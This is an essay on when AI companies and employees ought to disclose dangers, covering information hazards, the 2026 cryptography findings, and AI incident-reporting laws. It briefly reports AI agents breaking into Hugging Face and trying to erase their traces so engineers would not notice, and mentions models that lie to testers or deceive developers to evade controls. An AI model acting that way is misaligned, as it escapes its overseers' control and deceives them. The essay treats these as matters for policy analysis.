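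If the directors don't act, Marta should next tell the regulator, provided there is one with authority over the danger. Its officials can examine the test in confidence, including the dangerous details that she should not publish, and can act for people who would never understand a laboratory report. If the release date arrives and the regulator has done no more than acknowledge her report, she should go further. The regulator also needs some power. In 2024 California's legislators considered creating a Frontier Model Division, which could have advised the state's attorney general but not imposed fines. Saunders hoped that it would recruit experts to represent the public, and criticised Anthropic for getting it removed from the bill. Anthropic had argued that the division's mandate was vague and that it might harm smaller companies. Reporting a danger to the division would have been useful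 mainly if the attorney general listened to its advice.

If the company's conduct is legal, a regulator may have no rule to enforce. A legislature is then the better recipient, because its members can hold hearings and change the law. Saunders thinks that anyone making a decision that risks disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority available, and notes that Congress was mostly not told about the Manhattan Project. Fear of leaks should count against telling legislators only if it is based on a specific threat. For Marta's purposes, a few members of a relevant committee may be enough if they can stop the release. But these legislators answer only to one country's voters, so they should tell other governments too if the danger continues.

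Independent evaluators, who test models from outside the company, can rerun the test and find out whether Marta or her manager is right. That would give her the kind of evidence De George asks for, so she may want their help before she goes to the regulator. But they can seldom stop a release themselves, and they may depend on the company for access to its models. Telling them is enough only if they are free to pass on what they find to someone who can act.

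Disclosure to the press comes last because a published story cannot be taken back. Delmas argues that people should report to the public when the state is not a dependable recipient, but limits the argument to government wrongdoing. The argument extends most easily to a company when officials have heard about the danger and done nothing, because citizens then have a complaint against their own government as well. How the information is released also matters. Delmas contrasts the newspapers that summarised Edward Snowden's documents on American surveillance with WikiLeaks, which put 750,000 unedited military and diplomatic documents online. Marta should follow the newspapers' example and include her manager's view that the test was flawed, because she too would be misleading people if she left it out.

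If a release is hours away, an employee with a result to disclose may have to skip straight to whoever can stop it, even if that is a journalist. Once the company publishes the result, she has nothing left to disclose, even if it still releases the model. She may still think the release is wrong and resign or campaign against it, but the company will have told people what it owed them.

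## What may rightly be kept back

Marta should not publish everything she knows. If she gave a newspaper the exact questions that led the model to explain how to make the virus, some reader would try them. Her managers might say that publishing the result itself would also be dangerous, and add that the result is uncertain, would frighten people, or would help competitors. Any of these can be a good reason for silence, but they are also convenient for a company that would rather not talk.

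### Warnings and instructions

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper "Information Hazards" distinguishes several kinds. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because it supplies details an attacker lacks. An idea hazard can do harm without any details. For example, once physicists knew that nuclear fission might power a bomb, any country with enough physicists could start looking for a way to build one. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which publicly known facts matter.

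People can usually say that a danger from AI exists, and how large it is, without explaining how to cause it. Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction doesn't help anyone build a machine that kills people. A report that a model lies to its testers doesn't explain how to make a model lie, but a detailed account of how the testers caught it might help a later model avoid detection if developers trained it on that text.

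Marta's result is a slightly harder case. If the public learns that the model can guide a novice through making a virus, a would-be murderer learns which model to use. But he cannot use a model the company has not released, and the public gains most from hearing about the danger before release. If the model were already on sale, the company might reasonably spend a few days withdrawing or repairing it before saying why.

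Deciding whether to publish evidence is harder, because the best evidence for a danger is sometimes a demonstration that anyone could repeat. A transcript of the model's answers would prove Marta's claim but also tell people how to make the virus. She could show it to a biologist both sides trust and publish only the biologist's verdict.

With an idea hazard, where the general idea is itself dangerous, even a warning without details gives something away, and silence may too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that their governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. An idea hazard is a good reason to tell officials before the public. Warnings about AI should rarely pose this problem, because the general ideas, that a model might help with weapons or escape control, have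 been public for years.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced an information hazard in 2026, when their researchers found weaknesses in some cryptography while testing unreleased models. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information hidden. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it protects bank logins, calls, Wi-Fi and electrical grids.

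Anthropic had already published other attacks. It apparently published those that could not yet hurt anyone and kept back those that might. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published an attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, but the attack would require a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

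The government heard about the more dangerous findings long before the public did. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their progress was much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

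On 28 November, Cook (2026, *Cryptography in the Age of AI*) noted speculation that AI labs were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to suspect that they were not. Four days later, American officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It did not say which systems were weak or what the discoveries were.

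On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks. They did not name the weak algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

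A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how an attack on the old kind works, so keeping the methods secret did the public little harm. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their own switch to new encryption after the announcement. People also had some independent confirmation. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

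The companies could have said more about the size of the danger. "Not an immediate threat" and "we could plausibly break this with enough computing power" may both be true, but someone planning how to protect medical records would want to hear the second as well. The second statement would have shown attackers that the effort was worthwhile, but the NSA's call for immediate action had already done that.

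Outsiders cannot check that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly" without knowing when they found them. The companies had a fair reason to be vague, since exact dates might help rivals work out how fast unreleased models are improving, but naming the month would probably have been harmless. Eavesdroppers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so every month of delay puts more messages at risk. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly stay silent while the maker writes a fix, but here the replacement already existed, and defenders could have started installing it as soon as they heard. A few weeks to check the findings would be easy to defend, but several months would need a better explanation than the companies have given.

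*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but not about research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes cooperation between the labs and security agencies, and thinks responsible disclosure is essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves. But she says that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She declares in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on this.

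If Goldwasser is right, secrecy about the weaknesses can only gain time. That time is valuable if defenders use it, which they can't do unless someone tells them to. Her distinction between disclosure and discovery is less clear than it sounds, though, because other researchers cannot scrutinise an unpublished method. Her own field has a partial remedy in zero-knowledge proofs, which she helped invent in the 1980s and which let someone prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A lab that had fully broken a code could also prove it by solving a public challenge, without showing how.

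Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who say that both companies and Google had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had complied. The two companies' joint statement does not mention a pause, so a reader could easily conclude that the work was continuing. If the sources are right, candor required the companies to disclose the pause, and it is hard to see how doing so would have helped an attacker.

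### False alarms and the unilateralist's curse

An employee who discloses something may be wrong to do so, and the risk of a wrongful disclosure grows with the number of people who know. Suppose ten people know something that ought to stay secret, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that disclosure is justified. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty people it is about 92%. The same problem affects any group in which one member can act for all, because the outcome depends on whoever is most inclined to act. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016, and they recommend that each member give weight to what the others think.

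If two of the ten had to agree before disclosing anything, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would fall from 40% to about 9%. If three had to agree, it would fall to about 1%.

But by the same arithmetic, true warnings can fail. Suppose the ten people know about a real danger, but each has only a 5% chance of speaking because they fear for their jobs. The chance that nobody speaks is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If two have to speak before anyone listens, the warning fails about 91% of the time. And if each takes the curse to mean that an outspoken minority is probably mistaken, they may all stay quiet while privately agreeing that somebody should say something.

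What people stand to lose determines whether mistaken disclosure or mistaken silence is the greater worry. In most companies, an employee loses far more by speaking than by keeping quiet, so silence is the more tempting mistake. She should consult colleagues but give less weight to the opinion of anyone who would lose money if she spoke.

The unilateralist's curse is also much worse for instructions than for warnings, because nobody can take back a published method for making a virus. A mistaken warning does harm too, but people can correct it. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency told the whole state in error that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. The alert terrified people, but they went on with their lives afterward.

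Repeated false alarms teach people to ignore the next one. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the two companies joined more than 100 others in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. If the attacks do not come, those companies will find it harder to get attention again. But the deadline also lets readers check the warning, which is hard to do with a claim of a 10% chance of extinction over ten years.

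### Panic

*‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter that Moreno, a Republican senator, sent to Amodei on 5 October 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Moreno cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own 25%, and accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary". He said he could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction.

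The tension Moreno identifies is real, but it is between warning people about the product and building it. If the warnings stopped, the company would still build the same product and would sell shares in it to people who knew less. If anything, the share sale strengthens the case for disclosure, because investors would have a claim to know what the chief executive thinks of the product, in addition to their claim not to be killed by it.

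His fear of panic also has little support from research on disasters. Sociologists have studied behavior in fires, floods and explosions since the 1950s, and Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, concluded that panic is rare. More often, people do not believe the warning, or wait to see what others do. In 1977, during a fire that killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, a busboy took the microphone and told the audience to leave because another part of the building was burning. Some of them thought he was part of the comedy act.

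People do sometimes overreact. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. They numbered a few thousand, but about 144,000 people left. They had heard conflicting accounts for two days, and leaving for a while was fairly sensible when they didn't know whom to believe. Similar confusion followed the cryptography warnings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that seemingly mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, and that bitcoin plunged. An American official felt it necessary to say that people "don't need to hoard food". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still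 advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Fuller information might have upset some investors more, but it would have left much less room for rumour.

Some of what people call panic is ordinary politics. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who thought Congress should "act, and act with urgency". If people have a claim to information so that they can object and vote, then one purpose of that information is to move their representatives to act urgently.

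The research mostly concerns dangers that people can escape by leaving a building or a town, which they cannot do with human extinction. A person who hears about that danger for years may become depressed or fatalistic, and we can learn little about this from studies of evacuations. The studies do show that warnings work better when they include something to do, which supports one of Moreno's objections, that Amodei's commentary did not tell Americans how the technology could defend against the threats. A company that warns people should also tell them what could reduce the danger, including what regulators could require of the company.

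### Trade secrets

A bakery may keep its recipe secret, but it should tell a customer with an allergy that the cake contains nuts. Similarly, Marta's company may keep its code and training methods secret, but it may not hide the result of her test. That result is commercially valuable mainly because customers don't know about it, and a seller has no right to profit from that kind of ignorance.

Sometimes it is hard to warn of a danger without revealing the method that causes it. Suppose a developer finds that a new way of training makes models much more capable and also much more likely to deceive their overseers. Rivals would learn from a full warning that the method works. The developer could give the details to a regulator in confidence and tell the public that it has found more deception in its latest models, without saying how it trained them. Rivals would still learn a little, and some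 customers might leave. A legislature could make this fairer by requiring the same disclosure from every developer, so that an honest one would not lose business to a secretive one. Until then, disclosure may cost a developer business, but every other safety measure costs money too.

### National security

Intelligence officials have a more serious concern than competitors do. VandeHei reports that they fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to crack encryption. This justifies keeping the methods secure and carefully choosing who may see them. Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering much more, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a right to see significant findings first. Sam Altman has said the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field.

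The NSA's interests differ from the public's in one respect. It helps protect the country's codes, but it is also the country's main eavesdropper, so it can benefit from unknown weaknesses in other people's encryption. If it had the right to look first, it could keep such a weakness open for its own use. In this case it did the opposite, and according to VandeHei it warned the public sooner than even the companies had anticipated.

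Security is a much weaker reason to hide that the government supervises AI at all. VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, "like a secret regulatory regime". He approves of this work, but says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it quiet. An adversary could learn something from hearing which model they stopped and exactly why, but very little from hearing that they had stopped three and that one had been too good at planning cyberattacks. The same limited disclosure would show citizens that the danger was serious enough for their government to intervene, and they could ask whether it was also checking for loss of control. Secrecy also raises the question of whether voters can authorise a programme they know nothing about.

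### Uncertain evidence

If Marta's manager offered to repeat her test within two days, she should wait, because a second result would make any warning more credible. He has refused, so waiting would only leave less time before the release. Uncertainty justifies delay while somebody is trying to reduce it and people still have time to act on the answer.

After that, she should speak even if she is uncertain, and she can describe the result as disputed and not yet repeated. No experiment will settle the odds of extinction in time, but an insider who gives a figure can call it a personal judgment, which would meet Shendruk's objection to false scientific authority. That objection doesn't justify hiding the judgment from people whose lives depend on it, particularly when the person making it is still deciding what to build.

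Companies should also apply the same standard of evidence to good and bad news. A company that cites its own tests to advertise a model's skill at biology cannot fairly dismiss a dangerous result from the same tests as too preliminary to mention.

### What must be said anyway

A company should tell the people at risk now if it knows anything that would change what they do, or what they demand from the company or their government, unless telling them would help someone cause the harm. In that case, the company should tell them that it is withholding something and why, and have someone independent review that decision.

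At a minimum, people should hear that the danger exists, how bad and how likely the company thinks it is, how sure the company is of that estimate, who is at risk and when, and what anyone can do about it. Companies could still keep most trade secrets, because knowing how a company trains its models would seldom change what people outside it do. Fear of causing panic would not justify leaving anything out.

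By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI did fairly well on 5 December. They told people that the weaknesses existed and what to do about them, and they listed some of what they were withholding. They should have said more about how close they thought they were to breaking the encryption, roughly when they had found the weaknesses, and whether they had paused their research.

Marta could meet the standard in a few sentences by stating her result, her manager's objection and the release date, and adding that a regulator has the transcripts.

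## Legal rights to know, from toxic chemicals to AI

Marta could tell people what they most need to hear in a few sentences, but if she and her company both stay silent, a moral claim to that information can't force them to disclose it. Legislators faced the same problem with toxic chemicals. To write a rule that courts could apply, they had to decide what triggers disclosure, who must disclose, who receives the information, and what happens to those who don't comply. Several legislatures have now decided the same questions for AI, and they have mostly sent the most sensitive information to officials instead of the people at risk.

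### Bhopal and the Toxics Release Inventory

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The gas killed several thousand people within days, and many more died later. Most residents did not know what the plant stored or what to do if it leaked. Many ran, which made them breathe in more of the gas. A wet cloth over the face would have given some protection. Doctors did not know which poison they were treating.

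Union Carbide made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of a different substance sent more than 100 people to hospital in August 1985. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The Act requires sites that store more than a set quantity of a hazardous chemical to report it to the state, the local fire department and a local planning committee, which must include community groups and journalists as well as officials. If a dangerous quantity escapes, the site must alert the state and local authorities immediately and follow up in writing.

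The best-known part of the Act is the Toxics Release Inventory. Industrial sites with at least ten full-time employees must report each year how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land. A site usually has to report a chemical if it processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must put the figures in a database that anyone can search. The inventory doesn't limit how much a site may release.

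Anyone may also read the inventories of stored chemicals, the emergency plans and the written follow-ups to accidents. A company can withhold a chemical's exact name as a trade secret, but it must justify this to the EPA and still disclose the chemical's general class. A doctor who needs the name in an emergency can get it.

The government can fine companies that do not report, and the Act also lets "any person" sue them. The Supreme Court narrowed that right in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago company had not filed its forms for years, but it filed them all before an environmental group sued. The Court dismissed the suit because any fine would go to the Treasury and not help the group. People can therefore use the Act to get missing information from a company, but they usually can't have it fined for filing late.

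### What mandatory disclosure has achieved

Companies' reported releases of the inventory's core chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. It is unclear how much of this drop the inventory caused, though supporters often credit it, because there was no control group and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Companies could also lower their reported totals by changing how they estimated them. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with data from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measurements.

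There is better evidence that publicity worried the companies. Hamilton found in 1995 that firms in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the firms whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

The study with the strongest design concerns drinking water. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give their customers an annual report on water quality that included any violations of federal limits. Large utilities had to mail it to every customer, while smaller ones could publish it in a newspaper or announce that it was available. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and compared the change in violations at utilities that had to mail the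 report with the change at those that did not. They estimate that mailing reduced total violations by 30–44% and more serious health violations by 40–57%.

Most of these customers could not switch suppliers, so the improvement probably came from complaints, embarrassment or pressure on local officials. This supports the view that information is worth having even when people cannot escape a danger on their own. The smaller utilities only had to make the same facts available and improved less, which shows how much delivery matters.

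Restaurant hygiene grades are another well-known success that later research contradicted. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade in the window in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that this cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and traced the apparent effect to an earlier salmonella outbreak in southern California, which had made admissions unusually high before grading began.

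The water reports listed violations of numerical limits that the government had set, so customers could see whether their supplier had failed. AI developers, however, mostly set their own limits. The water violations were also common enough for Bennear and Olmstead to count, but nobody can measure in this way whether disclosure prevents a disaster that has never happened. The case for AI disclosure therefore has to rest partly on its effect on smaller failures.

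### Proposition 65 and the problem of too many warnings

In November 1986 California's voters passed Proposition 65, which comes closer to the medical model because it requires a warning to each person exposed. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it knowingly exposes anyone to a chemical that the state lists as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries. A business need not warn about a carcinogen if lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people, but it must prove this if someone sues. Penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private citizens may sue on the public's behalf even if they haven't been harmed. They keep a quarter of the penalty and can recover their lawyers' fees.

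These incentives encourage businesses to warn about almost everything. Suppose a shop is 99% sure that a product is below the limit, a sign costs $20, and a lawsuit would cost $50,000. The expected cost of leaving the sign out is 1% of $50,000, or $500, so the shop puts it up. Businesses face no penalty for needless warnings, so Californians see cancer warnings in parking garages, hotels and amusement parks. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, which forms when beans are roasted, and the state had to write a rule to exempt coffee. In 2017 businesses paid about $26 million in nearly 700 private settlements, and roughly three-quarters of it went to lawyers' fees and costs.

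Traditional warnings do not show how large a risk is, so a risk of one in 90,000 can carry the same sign as a risk of one in 100. Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2016 that such labels fail because they do not separate serious dangers from trivial ones, so people learn to ignore all the labels.

The law has still done some good, mostly by leading companies to change their products to avoid the label. In 2012 Coca-Cola and Pepsi had their suppliers change how they made caramel colouring after California listed one of its by-products. Megan Schwarzman and colleagues interviewed 32 people at large companies, most of whom said Proposition 65 had led their firms to reformulate products. These were companies' own accounts, but they fit the law's incentives well.

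If legislators made AI developers warn of any catastrophic risk, however small, every release would probably carry the same boilerplate warning. A useful AI warning has to give the size of the danger, or at least say whether it has grown since the last model. Proposition 65 also shows the problem with letting private citizens enforce a vague duty. Letting them enforce a specific duty, such as filing a form, is much less of a problem, because nobody can meet that duty by putting up a sign.

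### European conventions and courts

The Aarhus Convention, which European governments adopted in Denmark in 1998, requires public authorities to disclose environmental information. Anyone can ask for it without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to answer. When a threat to health is imminent, authorities must immediately release whatever they hold that would help people protect themselves, even if nobody has asked. People can challenge a refusal before a court or another independent body, and can complain to the convention's compliance committee. The convention probably covers little information about AI. A data centre's emissions would count as environmental information, but the result of a test of an AI model's skill with viruses probably would not.

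The European Court of Human Rights has gone further in some respects, though no article of its convention mentions hazards. *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998) concerned forty women who lived about a kilometre from a fertiliser factory in Manfredonia. An accident there in 1976 had released arsenic and sent 150 people to hospital, yet the authorities never told residents what risks they ran or what to do if it happened again. The Court held that freedom of expression does not oblige a state to collect and spread information on its own initiative, but it found that Italy had violated the women's right to respect for private and family life. Until the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994, they had lacked the information they needed to decide whether to keep living there. The women were therefore entitled to the information because of the danger, whether or not anyone asked for their consent.

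*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul. Experts warned the authorities in 1991 that methane might explode there, and in 1993 it did, killing 39 people, including nine members of Maşallah Öneryıldız's household. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life and stressed the public's right to information about dangerous activities. It added that informing the residents would not have absolved the authorities unless they had also taken practical steps to make the tip safe.

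Both cases involved a few people near one site, but *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned an area of about 2.9 million inhabitants where criminals had dumped and burned waste for decades. The Court held that Italy had failed to protect people living there, and it didn't require the applicants to prove that the pollution had made any particular person ill. It also ordered Italy to set up a public information platform.

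These judgments bind 46 states, including Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government. If the institute found that a model could help a novice make a virus and the government did nothing, a British resident could cite *Öneryıldız*. The claim would be new, and the government would reply that the danger was too speculative and too widely shared. The claim would also have to be against the state, because the Court does not hear cases against companies. Its judgments do not bind the United States, where most frontier developers are.

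### Incident reports under the new AI laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

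New York's legislature passed its own law in June 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reports go to a new Department of Financial Services office that large developers must fund. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

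The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it.

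| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
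| EU AI Act and code of practice | Presumed over 10^25 operations | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A short deadline only helps if the law counts the event as an incident. SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

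That last definition nearly fits what happened. *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) describes how the agents tried to erase traces of their behaviour to keep OpenAI's engineers from finding out. A determined attorney general could argue that OpenAI had to report this. But the developer decides first whether an event qualifies, and if lawyers can argue over a break-in by hundreds of agents, the definition is too narrow. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act repeats California's four definitions almost word for word. The European code would probably count such an attack as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and how it applies to a model still in testing is less clear.

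In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. It had earlier opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its own record suggests why a voluntary system is not enough. OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, as Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. In late September, the White House and the main developers agreed on safety commitments, including work with an outside evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a company that breaks one faces no penalty.

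### What reaches the public and what stays with officials

Californians can read the frameworks and the summaries that come with each release. They cannot read incident reports, employees' reports, or assessments of models that a company uses only in-house, because SB 53 exempts these from the state's public-records law. Large developers send the assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Carson argues that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing internally. If that is right, the public has the least information about the most dangerous models.

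The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that such documents might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the questions Marta asked the model, but not to withhold the fact that an incident happened once the danger has passed. The exemption also covers harmless reports as well as sensitive ones. Congress addressed the same worry about chemicals by letting companies withhold particular details and making the rest public. SB 53 already does this for the documents developers publish. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of information they removed and why.

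From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. Both must anonymize and aggregate the information, which will be hard to do without removing nearly everything of interest because there are so few large frontier developers. If only one serious incident happens in a year, people may learn little more from the report than that it happened. Officials in both states may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but the statutes do not require them to warn the public.

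Europe gives officials more information than it gives the public. Developers must send the AI Office detailed reports on their models, but under the code they publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act does require a public summary of the content used to train a model, which is useful to writers who suspect a company of copying their books but doesn't help people worried about engineered viruses.

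Developers also write most of what they publish in their own terms. A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes their duty as explaining "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so SB 53 doesn't set a standard they have to meet. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. The paper leaves open whether a law built around disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. Under the reasoning of *Öneryıldız* it can't, because the people beside the rubbish tip needed the methane dealt with as well as a warning about it.

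SB 53's one strong honesty rule bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith. If Marta's company releases the model with a report that omits her result, it will probably break both this rule and its duty to summarise its assessments. Her manager's best defence would be an honest belief that the test was flawed, but refusing to rerun the test would make that claim hard to sustain.

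### Who can enforce these rules

The people exposed cannot enforce any of this in court. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only large developers are liable for them. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right to sue. Members of the public may report incidents to either state's office, but staff are required to review only developers' reports. In Europe, companies that build products on a general-purpose model have an explicit right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, but ordinary residents do not.

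The American penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. European fines can be much larger, up to €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

A legislature could give people a stronger claim by borrowing from the chemical law and letting anyone sue a developer that fails to publish a required document. In federal court, a judge might ask how the plaintiff's injury differed from everyone else's. The Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), three months after *Steel Co.*, would help the plaintiff answer. The Court let a group of voters sue over information that, they argued, election law required a lobbying organisation to make public. It held that being unable to get the information was a sufficient injury, even though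 many other voters shared it. The Court has since become stricter about injuries, but it has not overruled *Akins*, and the federal injury rule doesn't bind California's courts.

But such a suit would help only if the law made the document public. Under SB 53, a citizen could demand at most the framework and the transparency report.

Congress may replace the state laws before anyone improves them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for incident reports and independent audits and aims to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By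 mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Audits would be a gain, since New York's legislators dropped them from the final RAISE Act. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a national law that sent reports only to federal officials could leave the public with less information than Californians have now. When Congress passed the chemical law in 1986, it left states free to require more, and California's voters chose to do so the following month.

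### Protection for employees who report

The remaining source of information is employees like Marta, and the laws protect them only if they tell the right people. SB 53 covers her because her job is to assess the risk of critical safety incidents. Her company may not punish her for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to keep her on during the case. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports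 with directors every quarter. That schedule would be too slow for a release three weeks away.

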